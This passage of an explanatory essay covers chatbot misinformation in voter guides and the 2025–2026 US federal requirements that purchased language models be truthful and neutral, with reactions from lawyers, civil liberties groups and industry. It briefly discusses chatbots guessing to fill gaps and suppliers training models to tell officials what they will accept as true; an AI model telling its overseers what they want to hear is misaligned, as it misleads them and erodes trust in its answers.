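A second investigation had worse results. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports on a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots, in which some chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time. Some of the difference may be because a whole guide gives a chatbot more opportunities to fill gaps with guesses than a single question does.

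### The federal truth-seeking requirement

The United States government requires the language models it buys to be truth-seeking. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids them from slanting their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

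In the terms used for Musk's proposal, the order requires true statements and good inquiry, but not that a model value truth as a final goal. A purchasing officer could not check whether a model has that goal.

Later documents had to turn this into requirements that suppliers can meet and officials can verify. The main ones are the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), and a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the GSA clause.

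| Document | What the supplier must do | Who judges, and with what consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Provide a truthful and neutral model | The agency. A supplier that does not correct a breach pays the cost of removing the model. |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | Hand over a usage policy, a summary of the model and its test scores, user guides and a way to report bad answers | The buying agency, which may ask for more, such as system prompts and tests for bias |
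| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Use "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, disclose known weaknesses and correct repeated errors for free | The department, which may withhold payment or end the contract |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and report any material loss of truthfulness within seven days | The government, which may run its own automated tests and suspend the model at any time |

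The order requires models to be truthful, but the two clauses mostly require only that suppliers try to make them so. Evans and colleagues similarly settled for a ban on negligent falsehoods.

An agency can judge some of this quite well. If a chatbot at a benefits office gives the wrong filing deadline, an official can look up the right one. The budget office also says an agency may ask about features that cite sources, which would help users check answers themselves.

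But the order also touches on contested questions. It includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI, which it calls a threat to reliable AI. Suppose an official asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring, and researchers disagree about what the research on this shows. The customer, rather than an independent body, decides whether the model's answer is truthful, and the customer has already published an opinion. A supplier that wants to be paid then has a reason to train the model to say what officials will accept as true, as a human simulator would.

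Supporters of the order also have a reasonable case. A customer may insist on accuracy, and the order leaves private use of AI alone. One of its examples is a real failure of accuracy, in which a model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in historical images because its developer had trained it to put diversity first. The order also lets suppliers comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions they give a model, without revealing its weights. Such disclosure seems useful, since users caught Grok's February 2025 instruction by reading the prompt. It is less useful when old instructions return through another part of the code, as xAI says happened that July.

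Lawyers and civil liberties groups objected mainly to the requirement's vagueness. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law, called the requirement "unworkable" both technically and contractually. By then, GSA had cut the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of its clause, along with a ban on embedding partisan judgments. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation did not object to testing models for bias, but said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause still left some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts had.

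Companies had the more practical complaint that many of them sell access to models somebody else built. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote that such contractors generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The budget office had anticipated part of this and told agencies to allow for how much a reseller can know.

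The requirement is in force but not yet in its final form. GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers template language and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. The budget office's memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.
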